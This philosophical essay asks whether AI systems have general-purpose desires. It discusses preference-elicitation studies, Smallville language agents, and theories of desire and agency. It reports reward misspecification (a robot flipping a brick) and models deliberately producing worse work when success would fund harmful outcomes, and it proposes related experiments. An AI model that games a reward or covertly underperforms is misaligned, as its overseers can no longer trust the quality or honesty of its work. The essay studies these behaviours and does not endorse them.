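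We can't infer a system's goal from its reward either. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down instead, which is what the badly chosen reward favoured. The CoinRun program had the right reward but learned something else that had always earned it.

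### What models say they prefer

Asking language models what they want seems to be a quick way to test for desires. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, and found that the choices fitted a consistent ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this with seven recent models. The outcomes were either government policies or numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or among animals of a given species.

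The method assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, and allows for some randomness in each choice. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more reliably the model should pick the outcome with the higher one. If the randomness in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1, equal utilities give each outcome a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the favoured outcome an 84% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 98%. Zhou and Ackerman fitted the utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, and at least 88% of the time for every model in every subject.

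According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online summary of the study, most of the preferences were sensible. The models preferred saving more lives to fewer, people to animals, and elephants to cockroaches. But they also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more highly than Christians, which the models' developers presumably didn't intend.

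A consistent ranking is weak evidence of desire. A person could rank the planets by beauty in the same order every time without ever acting on that ranking. The models' rankings were also broadly similar to one another, but that might be only because the models learned from similar text.

The rankings might also depend on the form of the question. Zhou and Ackerman predicted each model's answers from its other answers to questions of the same kind, so a ranking that changed with the phrasing could still have scored 94% within each phrasing. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language agents can sustain coherent goals, partly because their behavior is so sensitive to wording. This concern isn't based on these rankings, but it is a good reason to repeat the questions in several forms.

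### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferences affected anything besides answers to questions about preferences. They told a model that it was entering a competition and if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. In one example, the model had to write an essay arguing for more bike lanes, and winning would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. Matched prompts differed only in the outcome, which came from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking.

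This is close to the test that a general-purpose desire should pass. Bike lanes have no natural connection with pandas, so a model that wanted to save the pandas would have to use its knowledge of how to write a good essay for a goal it had never used that knowledge for.

A model that already does its best on a task can't do better for a reward, even if it wants the reward. The researchers first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but even a very forceful instruction to try hard didn't change the scores. They then chose persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese, where the instruction did help. Three language models judged each pair of texts in both orders and weren't told which outcome went with which text.

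The table shows how often the judges preferred the text from the first condition named, leaving out ties. Chance would be 50%.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant summaries | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 50% | 54% | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Told to try as hard as possible against not told | 84% | 81% | 81% | 62% | 77% |
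| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74% | 61% | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% | 30% | 47% | 44% | 41% |

Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, a preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any, while telling the models to try hard improved it in 25. The comparison between outcomes used 8,400 pairs of texts and gave an average of 51%, with an uncertainty range of about 49% to 54%. The data are therefore consistent with a small average effect, but not with one nearly as large as the effect of the instruction to try hard.

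Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, which counts against the possibility that the outcomes were too unimportant to matter. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't make the models write better than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before they answered didn't change the result.

One reader of the summary objected that the models could probably tell that the sponsor was invented. The reply was that harmful outcomes, such as paying for research on biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, appeared in the same invented competition and did make the work worse. The models also rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This answers part of the objection, since a model that ignored everything the prompt said about the sponsor would not have reacted to the weapons. But developers train models to react to harmful requests, and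 a model might do so even when it treats the story as fiction. A model that wanted to save pandas would have no reason to work for fictional ones.

Nobody has run the same experiment on people. Ines would rather save an elephant than a cockroach, but if she entered an essay competition to save one of them, she might write equally well for either. That would not show that she didn't care about elephants. She might already be trying her best, though the effect of plain instructions shows that the models were not. Or she might stop thinking about the elephant once she started writing about her essay topic, such as bike lanes. The prompts encouraged something like this by telling the models to focus solely on the essay topic.

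There is also some evidence on the other side. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to choose tasks they said they were more motivated to do, and that reported motivation was strongly correlated with effort and performance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* replies that a model that says it likes a task may just be predicting that it will do well. Similarly, a child who is good at sums may say she likes them, and her answer would predict her marks even if liking sums did nothing to improve them. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of success.

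Models' preferences may have more influence on behaviour that resembles the questions used to elicit them. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is similar to judging which outcome is better. The preferences may therefore be able to guide judgements without directing the models' other skills, which would make them evaluations more than general-purpose desires.

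The study's results are too narrow to support the suggestion in its summary that we should assume these models have no desires until someone shows otherwise. The experiment covered only one kind of desire, used one kind of question to infer it, and tested for one kind of effect. None of the seven models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results give good support to the narrower conclusion that a consistent ranking of outcomes does not establish a motive to bring them about.

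### A Valentine's Day party

The best candidates for desires in AI systems may be goals that someone writes down for them. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Each was a language agent, which is a language model connected to memory, tools or planning routines that let it act over many steps. Each had a short written biography and a growing record of what it had seen and done. The language model scored these memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them, and wrote a daily plan, which it could revise as things happened.

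One agent's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on most leading theories, an AI agent with a memory file has beliefs and desires. Its beliefs would be the statements in that file, and its desires would be the sentences that describe what it wants.

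They consider several accounts of what a desire is. On Robert Stalnaker's account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to have this disposition. On another account, associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them makes good sense of its behaviour. Little would unify the planner's many conversations that day without the goal of a party. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise proposes to count a system as an agent when we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one.

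A few theories imply otherwise because they tie belief or desire to consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an unconscious agent could be at most a borderline believer. If desiring something is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, an agent that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories don't tie belief or desire to consciousness, and that we could know that aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious.

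Agreement among theories doesn't settle whether the planner's desires are general-purpose, because some of these theories have very weak requirements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's view, a simple reinforcement learner could have beliefs, even though it might only link situations to moves.

Smallville's design is better evidence than that agreement. Facts and goals are separate sentences in a file, and one language model combines them, so the agent doesn't need a dedicated link for each pairing. If someone replaced the party with a campaign for mayor, the agent could use the same memories of its neighbours to look for votes. The relevant sentences are also together in the model's prompt, and language models combine facts much better when the prompt includes them than when the models have to recall them without writing them out.

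Still, parties and elections are common in the text that language models learn from, so the model may have followed a familiar script. A less familiar goal would be a better test. Suppose an agent wanted every resident to be indoors at noon on Thursday without anyone discovering why. It would have to work out from its memories who could be invited to lunch, who was ill in bed, and who would need to be told falsely that it was raining.

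There is also some doubt about whether a language agent's desires are its own. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, attributes to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini a condition that excludes puppets and fictional characters. Something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain each thing it does. They hold that language agents pass, because no person operating the agent has beliefs about each thing it will do. But if the language model has beliefs about how a party planner would behave, an agent playing that role begins to look like a character and the model like its author. Crediting the language model with more of a mind therefore makes it harder to credit the agent it controls with one.

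### Is a goal enough for a desire?

In 2022, Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. When such a model writes a paragraph, each word becomes part of its next input, but during training its outputs never affected what it saw next. It therefore could not learn to choose a word for what that word would let it do later. He acknowledged that developers often fine-tune models afterwards by reinforcement learning, which may change this conclusion.

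He later considered systems like those in Smallville in *The agency in language agents*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that these systems are agents, because they select their outputs by querying language models. According to the lecture slides, he nevertheless counts the Smallville inhabitants as agents, since their memories and reflections let them learn which outputs help with their goals. He considers plain chatbots a borderline case. He counts chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning as agents, with the reservation that their training deals with single prompts rather than whole conversations.

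Butlin disagrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about whether having a goal amounts to having a desire. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds. The state combines with the man's beliefs to produce action, but he sees nothing good about having radios on, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. It seems odd to say that he has any reason to turn them on. If he has none, a state can steer behaviour towards a result and still play too limited a role to be a desire.

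According to the slides, Butlin thinks a desire needs two further things. It must take part in practical reasoning, a process whose function is to select actions that serve the system's objectives. It must also come from processes that tend to make a creature's desires fit together. For example, if Ines's evening trips for milk keep making her late for choir, which she loves, she may come to care less about fresh milk. In Smallville, the designers fixed the agents' goals, and the agents reflected on their memories but never on what they wanted.

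The man with the radios could still have a general-purpose state. If a radio had no batteries, he might buy some, and if the house was locked, he might look for a key. His state would draw on whatever he knew, which is all that generality of means requires. But it has no tendency to adjust to his other concerns. Butlin's second condition therefore matters more for whether language agents have interests than for whether one goal can draw on many beliefs. It may also be too strict as a condition on desire, since someone born with an unalterable longing for the sea would still seem to want to see it.

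The condition on practical reasoning bears on generality because a language model might imitate someone who wants a party without choosing its actions for their results. Imitating a goal and pursuing it usually lead to the same behaviour, but an experimenter could distinguish them by giving the agent memories which imply that the usual way of inviting people would ruin this party, perhaps because the one resident who would stop it reads the town's noticeboard every morning. An imitator would tend to put up a notice anyway, as party planners in stories do, whereas a system that chose actions for their results would not.

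In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein reach a more cautious verdict about language models and the chatbots built on them. They take five conditions on mental representation from philosophical theories and argue that language models meet each one. They think that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act, and that the crucial question is whether a system's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but inconclusive. Goldstein co-wrote both papers, and the two verdicts are compatible, because a file that gives the model the same goal every day provides an agent with a stability that a chatbot may lack.

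Intentions raise a similar question, since an intention is partly a commitment that controls what someone does until it is carried out. The philosopher Iwan Williams compared representations inside language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He concluded that some of these representations are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it often activated features for a rhyming word before it began the line that would end with that word. When they replaced those features with features for another word, the model wrote a different line that led to the new word. The features influence many earlier word choices for the sake of a later one, but only until the line ends.

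### Goals in the prompt and goals in the model

A commenter on the 2023 post *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* raised a doubt about systems that are good at working out which action would produce the most of something. Such a system may plan like something that wants X when it is asked how to get the most X. The commenter asked whether the system would still want X if the next question were about Y, or would apply the same skill to Y.

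In Smallville, one language model wrote the plans of all 25 inhabitants. If one inhabitant had wanted to prevent another's party, the same model would have planned both the party and the sabotage, in separate calls. The party planner's goal lasted for days only because the software kept putting a sentence stating it back into the prompt. Without that sentence, nothing in the model would have maintained the goal. People also rely on written reminders, but someone who loses a shopping list usually still wants the milk that was on it.

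The goal can still be real, because the file is part of the agent, just as Ines's memory is part of her. The agent can combine a goal stored there with everything else in the file and with the model's knowledge. But the goal belongs to the agent as a whole and is almost no evidence of what the language model wants, if it wants anything.

By contrast, no prompt gave the models the rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured. The models' preference for elephants over cockroaches, for example, showed up across many separate questions, so it came from the models themselves. But it had no detectable effect on how hard they worked. So far, preferences that clearly persist across prompts have organised little of a model's behaviour, and the goals that clearly do organise it have mostly come from prompts.

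*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that had no clear objective but behaved in consistent ways, which differed between model families. The paper attributes these patterns to training data and model design. That origin doesn't rule out goals, since any goals a model has must have come from somewhere. But consistent behavior may be only a habit, as the CoinRun program's running to the right may have been. Telling a goal from a habit requires blocking the agent's usual way of reaching a result and seeing whether it finds another.

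The reaction to harmful outcomes is a better candidate for a persistent desire. The prompts asked for good work and didn't tell the models to object to anything, yet the models wrote worse when success would bring about something terrible. The main comparison hinted at the same effect. At the largest gaps in utility, texts written for the preferred outcome won more often, but only for policies, and apparently because the models did worse work for the policies they ranked lowest. A model that holds back on an essay about bike lanes because of such an aversion is at least using an unrelated skill to help prevent the outcome.

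The drop in essay quality could also be a trained response to alarming words, with poor work as a weaker form of refusal. An experimenter could separate these explanations by requiring the model to infer the harm. The prompt might say only that the sponsor will fund Project Heron, while a budget elsewhere in the same documents shows that Project Heron buys equipment from a laboratory, and a letter shows that the laboratory makes only weapons. No single sentence would be alarming. If the essays got worse only when all the pieces were present, the aversion would depend on what the model had inferred.

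The experimenter could then vary how the model can affect the project. In one version it could do so only by writing badly, in another only by choosing which of two equally good suppliers to recommend, and in a third only by telling a manager what the documents implied. A trained link from harmful words to poor work would show up only in the first version. A model with a general-purpose desire to prevent the harm would use whichever means it had, and would stop once it read that the sponsor had already cancelled the project.
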